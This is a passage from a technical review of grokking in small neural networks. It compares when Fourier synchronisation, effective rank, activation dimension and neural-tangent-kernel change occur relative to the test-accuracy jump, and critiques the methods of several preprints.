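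The lead is much shorter at p = 113 than at p = 59. This may be more because the plateau is shorter than because the circuit forms later. In the addition runs of the earlier version, grokking came at step 5,000 for p = 53 and at step 2,500 for p = 113, so at p = 113 there was less time for anything to change before test accuracy jumped. Three primes are too few to establish how the lead depends on p.

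### Untrained networks and other groups

Sivasankar also compared when each of the three readings had risen by the same amount above its untrained level, so that differences in starting level would not affect the order. The title of the latest version is still the claim that the task's own order comes first.

The range of values that a measure takes in untrained networks (the untrained null) is a better baseline than a formula for chance. The earlier version simulated chance by giving each neuron a random frequency, independently of the others. But real neurons all receive their input from the same embedding, so a frequency that happens to be strong there at the start can be the strongest in many neurons at once. The simulation leaves out these coincidences, which do occur in untrained networks.

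One variant in the earlier version shows that a fixed threshold can mislead. Sivasankar removed attention from a two-layer transformer and trained it on addition. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and this network had to predict the answer from a position that held neither a nor b, so it could not have learned to add. Yet its FSD had reached 0.80 by step 500, the first checkpoint. That reading could not have come from an addition circuit, and an untrained network of the same design might well have given a similar one.

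An untrained null is even more necessary outside modular arithmetic. Sivasankar extended the measure to finite groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the permutations of five objects. In many groups the order of the operations matters, and the structure is described by irreducible representations, which are blocks of related patterns, instead of simple waves. The permutations of five objects have seven blocks, with 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions. A random pattern is strongest in the largest block more often than not, so the neurons of an untrained network could seem to agree unless the measure corrects for block size.

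The earlier version tested this group with six seeds. The measure based on irreducible representations moved before grokking in all six, while the original Fourier measure did not. This was a second case in which the choice of basis determined whether the structure seemed to come early. The latest version covers six finite groups with 20 seeds each, and the result fails on the dihedral group D16 (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon), so choosing the task's own basis doesn't guarantee an early signal. Unfamiliar algebra is an unlikely explanation for the failure, because dihedral groups are closely related to modular addition, with rotations that combine by adding angles.

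### Memorisation also comes first

The latest version contains two negative results that limit what we can conclude from the leads. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than synchronisation did. A researcher waiting for training accuracy to pass its threshold would have had an earlier warning than the Fourier measure gave, and an equally reliable one, without looking inside the network.

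Memorisation comes before grokking almost by definition, so nobody would call high training accuracy a discovery about the generalising circuit. The same reasoning applies to any measure that moves early in every run. Even if it consistently moves long before the test-accuracy jump, that may only be because most things move early in training. A measure is more informative than memorisation only if it helps predict when grokking will happen.

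Synchronisation time was a weak predictor of grokking time, with a Spearman correlation of 0.18 across all the runs. This statistic compares the order in which the networks synchronised with the order in which they grokked. It would be 1 if the two orders were identical and around 0 if they were unrelated. The figure pools different tasks, which can hide a relation within each task or create one from differences between tasks, so a separate correlation for each task would be more informative.

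The data in the earlier version already suggested this. In its five addition runs with p = 97, the two networks that synchronised last were among the first to grok. Those two, with seeds 1 and 2, synchronised at step 2,500 and grokked at step 3,000, while the network with seed 0 synchronised at step 1,000 and grokked at step 4,000. Synchronisation preceded grokking in all five runs, so a test that counted only the order of events would have missed this pattern.

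In the multiplication runs, the discrete-logarithm structure still tends to appear before test accuracy jumps. Unlike high training accuracy, it is specific to the task, so it is useful for studying how the generalising solution forms, even if it is a poor predictor of the jump.

### The withdrawn claims

The earlier version went much further, calling synchronisation "A Causal Precursor to Grokking" in its subtitle and reporting that the FSD led grokking in all nine addition runs, by 500 to 3,000 steps (1,722 on average). These runs covered five primes with one to five seeds each, and saved checkpoints only every 500 steps, so the shortest leads were one checkpoint interval. Some of the reported timings were also inconsistent. For one run with p = 97, the paper gives an FSD of 0.84 at step 1,000 but puts the first crossing of 0.80 at step 1,500 in one table and 2,500 in another.

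The causal claim rested on an experiment with weight decay. Sivasankar copied a network at step 1,000, when its FSD was 0.84 and its test accuracy 10.6%, and trained each copy with a different weight decay. The copies grokked after another 3,000 steps with λ = 1, 1,500 with λ = 2 and 1,000 with λ = 3. Sivasankar concluded that the circuit was complete at step 1,000 and that grokking then only required weight decay to remove the memorising solution.

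But every copy started with the same degree of synchronisation, so the experiment can't show what synchronisation does. It shows only that weight decay affects the length of the plateau. A causal test would have to disrupt or strengthen synchronisation while leaving the rest of training alone, and see whether the grokking time changed.

Other results in the same version make it doubtful that the circuit was complete. The FSD came from the neurons in the first of two layers, but the grokked network relied more on the second. When Sivasankar set the output of the first layer's neurons to zero, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 88.0%, whereas zeroing the second layer's neurons reduced it to 11.8%.

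The paper also calculated a version of restricted loss, keeping only the seven most common frequencies in the second layer's neurons. This loss fell below 0.5 at the same checkpoint as grokking in eight of the nine runs and 1,500 steps later in the ninth. Sivasankar counted this in favour of the FSD, which moved earlier in every run. The comparison is uneven because a loss of 0.5 means giving the right answer a probability of about 60%, and a network that does this on a typical pair is already close to grokking. If anything, the result suggests that the waves in the second layer could not yet solve the task when the first layer synchronised.

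The latest version withdraws the claims that synchronisation causes grokking and that it predicts when grokking will happen. The memorisation baseline and the correlation of 0.18 leave little support for prediction, and the weight-decay experiment did not test causation. The latest version still makes a narrower claim about the order in which structure becomes visible in different bases.

Truong cites the older figures, a range of 500 to 3,000 steps and a mean lead of about 1,700, as a contrast to the fall in rank that follows the jump. The citation was accurate at the time, because Truong's paper came out before the latest version of the preprint. Those figures come from nine addition runs without a holding rule, and the newer leads of 405 to 1,960 steps do not update them because they are for multiplication.

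## Timing rank and dimension

A Fourier measure can miss a circuit if the numbers are in an unsuitable order. Rank doesn't have this problem, because reordering the numbers doesn't change how many directions a matrix uses. But researchers count directions in different ways and in different parts of the network, and they date the change in that number anywhere from more than 200,000 steps before grokking to more than 20,000 steps after it.

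### Ways of counting directions

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretch along a set of perpendicular directions, and its exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. Exact rank is a poor guide to training because small singular values rarely reach exactly zero.

Effective rank gives weak directions less weight. Truong squares each singular value σ, divides by the sum of the squares to get shares p that add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

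pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 0.75 of the sum of squares and the others for about 0.083 each. The entropy of these shares is 0.84, and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 2.3. Other common measures give different values for the same matrix.

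| Measure | Calculation | Value for 3, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of non-zero singular values | 4 |
| Effective rank, unsquared | As above, with shares σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 3.46 |
| Effective rank, squared | As above | 2.31 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.71 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / largest σ² | 1.33 |

The measures lower in the table depend more on the largest singular value. If that value grows while the others stay the same, effective rank and stable rank both fall, even though the matrix still has the same number of directions.

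The same formulas apply to activations, the values that a layer produces for each input, with the variance along each direction in place of σ². Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape that the activations form. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 because they vary equally in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a single angle locates each point.

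### Whether low rank arrives with the jump

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) largely repeated the setup of Nanda and colleagues and tracked the singular values of the transformer's weight matrices. They report that the validation loss dropped just as the matrices began to turn low-rank. Without weight decay, a network trained on 30% of the table neither generalised nor developed low-rank weights. A workshop paper from the same project, *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yunis et al., 2024), also reports that the drop in loss and the drop in rank coincide.

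Yunis and colleagues judged the coincidence from plots. They defined effective rank as the entropy of the unsquared singular values, without taking the exponential. Leaving out the exponential makes the halfway point of a fall appear later. If an effective rank falls from 48 to 12, it is halfway at 30, but its logarithm is halfway only when the rank reaches 24.

Truong disagrees that the changes coincide. To follow the rank well past the jump, Truong trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for up to 200,000 steps. In each run, Truong held the weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm that ordinary training reaches at grokking. Truong tried nine multiples for addition, from 1.00 to 1.40, and seven for multiplication, with six seeds each. Truong defines the compression time as the first step after grokking at which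 the embedding's effective rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall.

With grokking dated at 90% test accuracy, the median lag was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. At the jump, the rank was typically 3 to 5 times its final value.

Measuring rank at the jump can also miss differences between networks that appear later. On addition, the networks with budgets of 1.00 and 1.05 had ranks of 46 and 48 at the jump. The rank then fell to 12 with the larger budget but only to 42 with the smaller one, where test accuracy levelled off near 99%. Truong left the smaller budget out of the timing comparison because those networks never really compressed.

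Larger budgets delayed grokking, which fits the norm-based accounts of the delay. The Spearman correlation between budget and grokking time was 0.85 on addition and 0.90 on multiplication, but for compression time the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.18. Truong's explanation is that a network with a larger budget groks later but has a lower rank by then, so its rank has less left to fall. An earlier analysis with fewer budgets had given correlations of 0.95 and 0.40 for compression time, which suggested that the same process controlled the timing of both grokking and compression. Truong dropped that interpretation when adding more budgets weakened the correlations.

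The excess rank at the jump also appears when the norm isn't fixed. In MLPs with ordinary weight decay, the embedding's rank fell after grokking from 37 to 18 on addition, and from 23 to 3 on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Participation ratio and stable rank also fell.

The excess is smaller in transformers. In one-layer transformers with fixed norms, the rank at the jump was about 1.3 times its final value for the embedding and about 1.5 times for the output matrix. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, or 0.63 of the grokking time. These figures are less reliable because only 16 of the 21 runs reached 90% accuracy, and runs with the same budget took from about 1,000 to over 100,000 steps to grok.

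### The beginning and the end of the fall

Yunis and colleagues describe when the rank of the weights begins to fall, while Truong dates when the fall is nearly complete, so both can be right. Truong's rule also searches only the steps after grokking, so it can't give a date before grokking.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of 90%. If the rank must complete 80% of its remaining fall, the lag is 0.65 times the grokking time, or about 11,000 steps; at 95%, it is 1.46 times, or about 25,000 steps. The rank therefore completes most of its remaining fall fairly soon after the jump, then takes more than 13,000 further steps to go from 80% to 95%. Truong's firmest claim is that the lag is at least 10,000 steps, which applies only to the end of the fall.

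In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) date the other stages. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and recorded them every 250 steps. All 30 memorised the training data within 250 steps, and 29 grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. They use the unsquared version of effective rank, mainly on the matrix that feeds the transformer's hidden neurons. They also count how many of a matrix's strongest directions must be kept for the network's outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. The table shows each event's mean lead over the point where test accuracy reaches 95%.

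| Event | Mean lead (steps) |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway down | 1,966 |
| Effective rank starts to fall | 1,888 |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | 1,026 |
| Directions needed for the outputs are halfway down (three matrices) | 740 to 960 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | −905 |

These dates all come from the same 29 networks, so they are easier to compare than dates from separate papers. The number of directions needed falls at about the same time as the excluded loss rises, which Mehendale and Chopra interpret as the removal of the memorising parts of the network. The restricted loss falls earlier, so the useful Fourier circuit is already forming by then. This fits the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

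The rank starts to fall before test accuracy reaches the threshold only because the threshold, 95%, is so high. Accuracy already averaged 34% when the fall began and had reached 10% in 28 of the 29 seeds, so with a 10% threshold the fall would almost never start first. The steepest part of the fall more clearly lags, coming after the 95% mark in 27 seeds. A check on artificial curves showed that the method can date a sudden fall up to 500 steps too early, so the lag of 905 steps is more likely to be too short than too long.

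Across seeds, the timing of the steepest fall also varied with that of the jump, with a scatter of 506 steps around the grokking time and 4,234 around the memorisation time. At step 10,000, the 12 networks that had grokked had 99% of their squared singular values in an average of 43 directions, against 77 for the 17 that had yet to grok and 84 for the one that never did. Low rank in this matrix therefore comes with the transition and isn't just a result of training for 10,000 steps.

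These runs stopped at step 25,000, too early to test Truong's long lags, but they show that layers compress at different times. The embedding's count of directions fell at the grokking time and kept falling afterward, while the counts for the other three matrices were already halfway down by then. Truong also used the embedding, so part of the long lag may come from that choice. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues, 2025), which Truong cites, found that the embedding's rank hardly changed under weak weight decay, while the first layer's rank fell.

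### How much of the fall comes before the jump

Truong also measured how much of the total fall was over by the grokking time:

share = (starting rank − rank at grokking) / (starting rank − final rank)

The share of the total drop in rank that had occurred by the jump was 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm, 0.25 in the same transformer with it, and 0.66 in an MLP. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread. If the rank started at 50 and ended at 10, it would be about 15 at the jump with a share of 0.87, and 40 with a share of 0.25. Whether a study finds that most of the compression comes before or after grokking can therefore depend on one component of the architecture.

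Truong tested scale invariance, a natural explanation, and rejected it. LayerNorm makes later calculations insensitive to the overall size of their inputs, so the network might answer correctly while its embedding still has a high rank, and compress later. Truong used a transformer that rescaled only the embedding's output, and decided beforehand that the explanation required a share below 0.40. The share was 0.90. This rules out rescaling at the embedding as the cause, but not rescaling in later layers or LayerNorm's other effects, such as subtracting the mean.

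The LayerNorm comparison is easy to interpret because it changes only one component, but it has few seeds and stops at 60,000 steps. Truong therefore claims only that LayerNorm delays compression and treats the size of the effect as uncertain. If the rank was still falling at step 60,000, the share would also be too high, because the formula would treat the rank at that step as final.

Measuring the fall in rank from initialisation causes a different problem, because random initial weights spread over all directions and their decay lowers the rank by itself. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, this decay left only 2% of the initial weights by step 4,000. It lowered the effective rank of the matrix feeding the hidden neurons to a plateau at about 60% of its starting value, and the rank fell again around grokking. The share of the fall that came before grokking was 68% when measured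 from initialisation, but only 37% when measured from the plateau.

Truong measures shares from initialisation, so the 0.87 for the transformer without LayerNorm may come partly from the fading of its initial weights. It is therefore not strong evidence that the network simplified before it generalised. Mehendale and Chopra get a similar share for the embedding, 78%, when they include this early decay. Their shares vary between matrices and are as low as 38% for one attention matrix.

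The rank can also fall again long after the test-accuracy jump. In some of Truong's MLPs with weak weight decay, the embedding had a rank of about 22 at grokking and stayed there for a long time. Then the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. If training had stopped before this second fall, the network would have seemed fully compressed at the jump.

### A late fall that generalisation doesn't need

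A fall in effective rank after grokking may have little to do with generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra also trained 15 MLPs on addition modulo 97, with squared error as the loss. These grokked at about step 12,600. Their effective rank peaked at about 116 out of a possible 128, began to fall about 6,400 steps after grokking and ended at 104. The fall began after grokking in every seed, and in all 30 runs on two further tasks.

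This fall in rank came from the growth of strong directions. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value of the first layer doubled, while the weaker half of the directions kept their size. By then the gradients were so small that a constant in AdamW, which normally only prevents division by zero, controlled the size of its updates. When the researchers continued three runs from step 20,000 with a larger constant, the rank rose slightly instead of falling, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

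Weight decay also had the opposite effect from what a simplification account would suggest. The late fall was 15% without weight decay and only 0.5% with the strongest setting (λ = 0.1), because weight decay limited the growth of the strong directions. The second fall in some of Truong's MLPs might have a similar cause, since the weight norm grew there too.

Counting directions by accuracy can also suggest compression that didn't happen. In the same MLPs, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the test accuracy fell from 110 near grokking to 65 at step 20,000, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed at about 122. The typical margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer had more than quadrupled, so the researchers could delete more directions before any answer changed. A lag measured with the accuracy-based count would therefore reflect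 the timing of the margin's growth.

### Activations, loops and description length

Studies of activations often find that dimension falls before the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier preprint with the same lead author as the audit of embedding rank. It measures the entropy of the activation variances in the last hidden layer, divided by its largest possible value. In each of 10 seeds, this normalized entropy fell below 0.609 before test accuracy reached 99%, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. In a layer of 128 units, 0.609 would correspond to an effective rank of about 19.

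The two preprints report opposite orders, but they time different events. The earlier one compares when activations cross a threshold with when accuracy reaches 99%, while the later one compares when the embedding has nearly finished compressing with when accuracy reaches 90%. Each paper's choices favour the order it reports. Truong and colleagues also saw the entropy fall in MLPs that never grokked, so low-dimensional activations can't be enough for generalisation.

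*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports much longer leads. In MLPs trained on modular addition, the participation ratio of the deepest layer's activations fell below half its starting value at around step 15,000 to 25,000, whereas grokking came at around step 250,000 to 500,000. Elsewhere the paper describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and collapsing near grokking. This is hard to reconcile with such an early halving, so the order of the two events is better supported than the size of the lead. The paper's definition of grokking also lengthens the lead, because it requires test accuracy to stay above 99.9% of training accuracy for ten evaluations in a row.

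Intrinsic dimension changes closer to the start of the accuracy rise. *Less is More* (2025) estimated it in the last layer of a small transformer trained on addition modulo 197. The estimate uses small groups of neighbouring activations and compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The dimension rose for the first few thousand steps. In the runs that went on to grok, it then fell as validation accuracy began to rise. The two changes happen together, although the paper calls the fall a prediction of grokking. The calculation needs only the training data, so it could signal that generalisation has begun when no test set is available.

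The measured direction of change can depend on how often a study samples the transition. *Relating Regularization and Generalization Through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Truong, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dimension of the last layer rose briefly as generalisation began and then fell below its earlier level. A study that sampled only a few checkpoints could catch the rise, the fall or neither.

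Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops in the embedding, which numbers arranged on a circle should form. Truong reports that their measure of loops rose sharply around grokking, about 1,000 steps after test accuracy, and that the embedding's local dimension fell before the loop became apparent. This lag is much shorter than Truong's 17,000 to 18,000 steps, but Tang and colleagues found it by computing the time shift that best aligned the two curves, not by waiting for the measure to settle. We therefore can't tell from the two lags whether the loop forms before the embedding finishes compressing.

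In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2025) estimated how far they could compress a coarsened copy of the weights. According to Truong, this description length rises during memorisation and falls at generalisation. It responds to changes that rank ignores, such as how precisely the network needs each weight. But because it is a single figure for all the weights, it can't show which layer changed first.

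### Imposing a low rank

If a fall in rank helps cause grokking, networks that start with a low rank should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones, which limits its rank throughout training. Splitting a matrix changes how it trains even without a rank limit, so they compared each rank-limited network with a split network that had no rank limit.

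In the MLP, splitting the matrix sped up grokking, and capping the rank slowed it down. The ordinary MLP grokked at about step 12,500, the split MLP without a cap at about step 1,700, and the split MLP capped at rank 32 at about step 4,100. Without the uncapped split MLP as a control, the cap would have appeared to help.

The finished transformers needed about 13 directions in the matrix feeding the hidden neurons. Capping that matrix at 32 directions left the mean grokking time almost unchanged, at 14,350 steps compared with 14,100 for the control. Caps of 24 and 16 delayed grokking and made it less reliable. Capping the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs, even though the finished embedding needed only about eight directions and the cap was higher than that in 15 of the 20 runs.

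Kazanskii got the opposite result by constraining the activations after 2,000 steps of normal training. Penalising variance outside a chosen number of directions brought grokking in the MLP forward from a mean of about 362,000 steps to about 7,000. But runs with the loosest limit tried, 64 directions, were the fastest on average, and those with limits of eight or fewer were slower and less consistent. If low dimension itself were responsible, a tighter limit should have helped more. The penalty also shrinks the activations, so it may work partly as extra regularisation.

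The two experiments constrain different things at different times. A cap applied from the first step restricts the network while it is still learning the right frequencies, so that experiment can't show whether compressing the weights late in the plateau would make the jump happen earlier. Testing that would require reducing the rank of a network that has already memorised the training data, and comparing it with a copy whose weights shrink by the same amount but keep their rank.

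## Timing the change of the kernel

Rank and Fourier structure describe a network at one checkpoint, while the neural tangent kernel describes how it would respond to the next update. Several theories of grokking predict that this response stays nearly the same during memorisation and changes later, but there is much less evidence on when it changes in real runs.

### Two ways to follow the kernel

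For a network with one output f, the empirical neural tangent kernel at a pair of inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, a list of how strongly each weight affects the output on x. "Empirical" means the gradients are computed at the network's actual weights at that step. If a small gradient descent step with learning rate η corrects an error of size e on x′, the output on x changes by about η · e · K(x, x′).

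The simplest way to follow the kernel is to measure its distance from the kernel at initialisation, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. The other way is to measure how well it matches the labels y:

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

where ‖K‖ is the size of the kernel, calculated in the same way as the distance. Suppose there are two inputs, labelled +1 and −1, and K(x, x) is 1 for both. If the entry linking them is −1, correcting one input also helps the other and the alignment is 1. If that entry is 0, the alignment is 0.71, and if it is +1, the alignment is 0.

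Doubling every entry of a kernel leaves its alignment unchanged but moves it by a distance equal to its original size. Alignment and distance can therefore give very different times for the kernel's change when the weights grow or shrink.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A very small two-layer network shows how the kernel can stay fixed or change while the network learns the same function. Its output is a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the first-layer weights and a is the second-layer weight. The target is x₁, the two inputs are uncorrelated, and b₁ and b₂ start at zero. The kernel then has one coefficient per input, which measures how readily the network learns from that input. The table gives these coefficients before and after training with very small steps.

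| Starting value of a | x₁ before | x₁ after | x₂ before | x₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.02 | 100 | 100.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.000 | 0.01 | 1.005 |

With a = 10, a tiny change in b₁ is enough to fit the target, so the kernel barely changes. This is called lazy training. With a = 0.1, the weights have to change a lot, and the kernel grows and ends up twice as sensitive to x₁, the input that matters, as to x₂. This is called feature learning. Both networks solve this task because the starting kernel already suits it, but on harder tasks a lazy network may fit the training data and fail on other inputs.

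### Late feature learning without weight decay

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues looked for the simplest task on which a network would start lazy and learn features late. They trained a two-layer network to predict the square of one hidden combination of D random inputs, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The starting kernel strongly favours linear functions and needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic one, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. When the training set is between these sizes, the network can generalise only if its kernel changes.

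In this model, the kernel depends on the weights only through two averages, and the test loss splits exactly into three terms computed from those averages. Kumar and colleagues can therefore see which part of the loss falls late. The test loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function to the data. The weights began to align with the target around epochs 1,000 to 2,000, and the test loss then fell.

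This timing supports late feature learning, but it isn't a lead in the sense used for the other measures. The misalignment is one of the three terms that add up to the test loss, so the two curves can't move independently. The group also doesn't give a threshold for the start of alignment or report the number of seeds.

The weight norm rose during this run, as it did in a network the group trained on addition modulo 23, also without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not always require the norm to fall. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising can be fairly short, though. In a modular-addition run of this kind, training accuracy reached 100% by about epoch 2,000, and the network generalised around epochs 3,000 to 4,000.

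The stronger evidence comes from varying how lazy training is. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a factor α and divided the learning rate by α², which keeps the initial speed of learning the same. With a larger α, smaller changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training is lazier. Increasing α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small enough α removed it. The same happened in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the delay vanished at α = 0.15.

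Output scale and weight decay also had opposite effects on the delay in that transformer. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the delay was long. Raising λ to 5 removed it, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. *Position* (2025) attributes both effects to the size of the initial weights relative to the target, so enlarging the target or shrinking the initial weights should also remove the delay.

The match between the starting kernel and the task also matters. The group replaced the labels with patterns that are progressively harder to learn with the starting kernel. The network generalised immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and failed on the 100th.

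These interventions show that the starting kernel affects the length of the delay, but they do not show when the kernel changes. After a lazy start, the kernel could change early in the plateau or only at the jump. The group also compared the transformer with a linearised copy, which keeps the transformer's gradients from initialisation. The transformer's loss quickly departed from the copy's, but it did not grok until much later. They conclude that the change from lazy training to feature learning is a sufficient mechanism for grokking but not a necessary one.

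### What the theorems say about timing

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a network with a fixed kernel learns modular addition poorly. The starting kernel treats all numbers alike, so a network that keeps it must do equally well, on average, on every table made by relabelling the numbers. There are so many of these tables that the network can't do well on them unless it trains on at least a fixed share of all possible pairs, however large the modulus p is. The paper also proves that a moderately wide network can fit its training data with the starting kernel. We should therefore expect a lazy network to memorise its training data on this task without generalising.

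A network that leaves the lazy regime can need much less data. If its largest weight stays small, the share of pairs it needs to answer correctly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p^(1/3) as p grows. With little enough data, the kernel must change before the network can generalise well. But the theorem doesn't show how much earlier the change must come, and because it concerns growth with p, it doesn't establish whether 30% of the pairs is too few to generalise well without that change at p = 113.

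The group also tracked the kernel's distance from initialisation in a two-layer network. It barely changed before the network fitted the training data and changed drastically afterwards, which is the order the lazy account predicts. The size of the later change is harder to interpret because, with the loss they used, a network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its output scores, which may enlarge the kernel without changing what the features represent.

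They report that simple transformers also leave the lazy regime only after overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with the transformer of Kumar and colleagues, which diverged from its linearised copy early. The results may differ because the two groups used different setups or different criteria for leaving the regime.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, derived an approximate date for the change. Their networks start with weights a large factor α above a standard size and train with a small weight decay λ. (This α scales the starting weights, not the output.) The large weights make training lazy, as in the network that started with a = 10. Weight decay then shrinks them in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. They lose the extra factor of α at about

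t = (ln α) / λ

Until just before this time, the network makes the same predictions as its starting kernel would. Soon after, the network approaches a solution that fits the data with small weights. The proof covers smooth networks whose output starts at zero, in the limit of very large α.

The formula can be checked against one of their experiments, in which they trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The formula predicts the change near step 230,000. The model fitted the known entries within about ten steps, and its test loss dropped after roughly a million. The prediction is therefore several times too early, but it accounts for most of the delay on a logarithmic scale.

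The formula can't establish the order of events around the jump, even when it is accurate. The theorem guarantees a change within a chosen percentage of the predicted time if α is large enough. Ten per cent of 230,000 steps is 23,000 steps, far more than the leads of about 1,000 steps reported for many other measures.

The theorem also shows why raw distance can be a misleading measure of kernel change. During the lazy phase the weights shrink a great deal but keep nearly the same direction. In a two-layer network of this kind, halving all the weights divides every kernel entry by four, so the kernel moves by 75% of its original size while its alignment stays the same. Weight decay alone could therefore push the distance past a threshold before the alignment changes. Dividing each kernel by its own size before comparing them removes this effect.

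Leaving the lazy regime doesn't always improve generalisation. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the starting kernel. The network's test accuracy reached 100% early and fell to nearly 50% after long training, a reversal they call misgrokking. A change in the kernel is evidence of progress only if the new features suit the task.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also divides training into a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow drift towards a feature-learning one. Weight decay seems to affect how abrupt the change is. The paper notes that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay, and Lyu and colleagues found no sharp transition in modular addition without it.

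### A delay with a fixed kernel

Kim's theory shows that generalisation can be delayed even if the kernel never changes. It starts with a model that is linear in its weights, so its gradients and kernel are constant. The possible movements of the weights fall into three groups: those that change the training outputs, those that change only outputs on unseen inputs, and those that change no outputs at all. Training error quickly corrects the first group. Nothing but weight decay acts on the other two, and at a much slower rate, approximately

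ηλ / (1 − β) per step

where β is the momentum, the share of each update carried over into the next. Random starting weights can distort the predictions on unseen inputs until this slow decay removes the distortion. In a solvable example, the training loss reached its floor within a few hundred steps and the test loss kept falling at the slow rate. A late fall in test loss is therefore not enough to show that the kernel changed.

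Kim then compared the theory with a real network, the two-layer run on addition modulo 17. With η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the predicted rate is 0.0006 per step. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, so the remaining excess halved about every 1,500 steps instead of the predicted 1,200. Kim describes this as agreement within 25%. But the agreement depends on the test loss still having a slope along the slow directions at the end of training. Without that slope, the theory predicts a rate of 0.0012 instead of 0.0006.

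A second comparison provides evidence that the features changed. At step 2,000, during the plateau, Kim calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of all the network's gradients, and used it to find the weight directions that affect only unseen outputs. The part of the weights along those fixed directions decayed several times more slowly than the theory predicted. Kim concludes that the Jacobian rotated substantially as the network grokked, so the directions found at step 2,000 no longer described the network well.

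This interpretation is reasonable but indirect. The run uses only one seed and one architecture. The Jacobian comes from a single checkpoint, so it can't show when the rotation happened. The gradients could also rotate without changing the kernel, because their inner products stay the same if they all rotate together.

Kim also trained the network with 27 combinations of learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum (β), all from the same initial weights. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the grokking time was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). This supports the idea that weight decay determines how quickly grokking happens, but it doesn't show whether the kernel stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues expect the same dependence on λ if the kernel changes, because weight decay moves the kernel at a rate proportional to λ.

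### Separating fitting from generalising

Change in the kernel before the memorisation time may only reflect fitting. Change during the plateau that follows can't be needed to get the training answers right, but it could still come from shrinking weights or growing output scores, so the kernels need rescaling before they are compared.

The kernel can also change while the hidden features stay almost fixed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes an early regime in which the second layer fits the data and the first barely moves. Changing the second layer alters the first layer's gradients, which changes the kernel. Tracking each layer's contribution to the kernel separately would help identify this case.

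Kernel alignment is more informative on test inputs than on training inputs, because memorisation alone can make a kernel match the training labels. Kumar and colleagues calculate the starting kernel's alignment on test inputs. A network that memorises but never groks would be a useful control, since any change that also appears in that network isn't enough for generalisation.

The most direct test would be to fit the training data using only the kernel from each checkpoint and measure test accuracy. If the kernel from step 4,000 generalised well but the network didn't until step 6,000, useful features would have formed 2,000 steps before the jump. Kumar and colleagues make this comparison for the kernel at initialisation. Repeating it throughout training would give a progress measure with its own event time.

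None of these studies reports event times for the kernel across many seeds, so there is no lead time to compare with those for Fourier structure and rank. The amount of computation required may be part of the reason. In the setup of Nanda and colleagues, about 3,800 training pairs with 113 outputs each give a full kernel with nearly 190 billion entries. *Why Do You Grok?* uses only the first output, which cuts a kernel of that size to about 15 million entries. The full training kernel of Kim's p = 17 network has only about 7 million entries, few enough to recompute at many checkpoints and in many seeds.

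## Timing the learning coefficient

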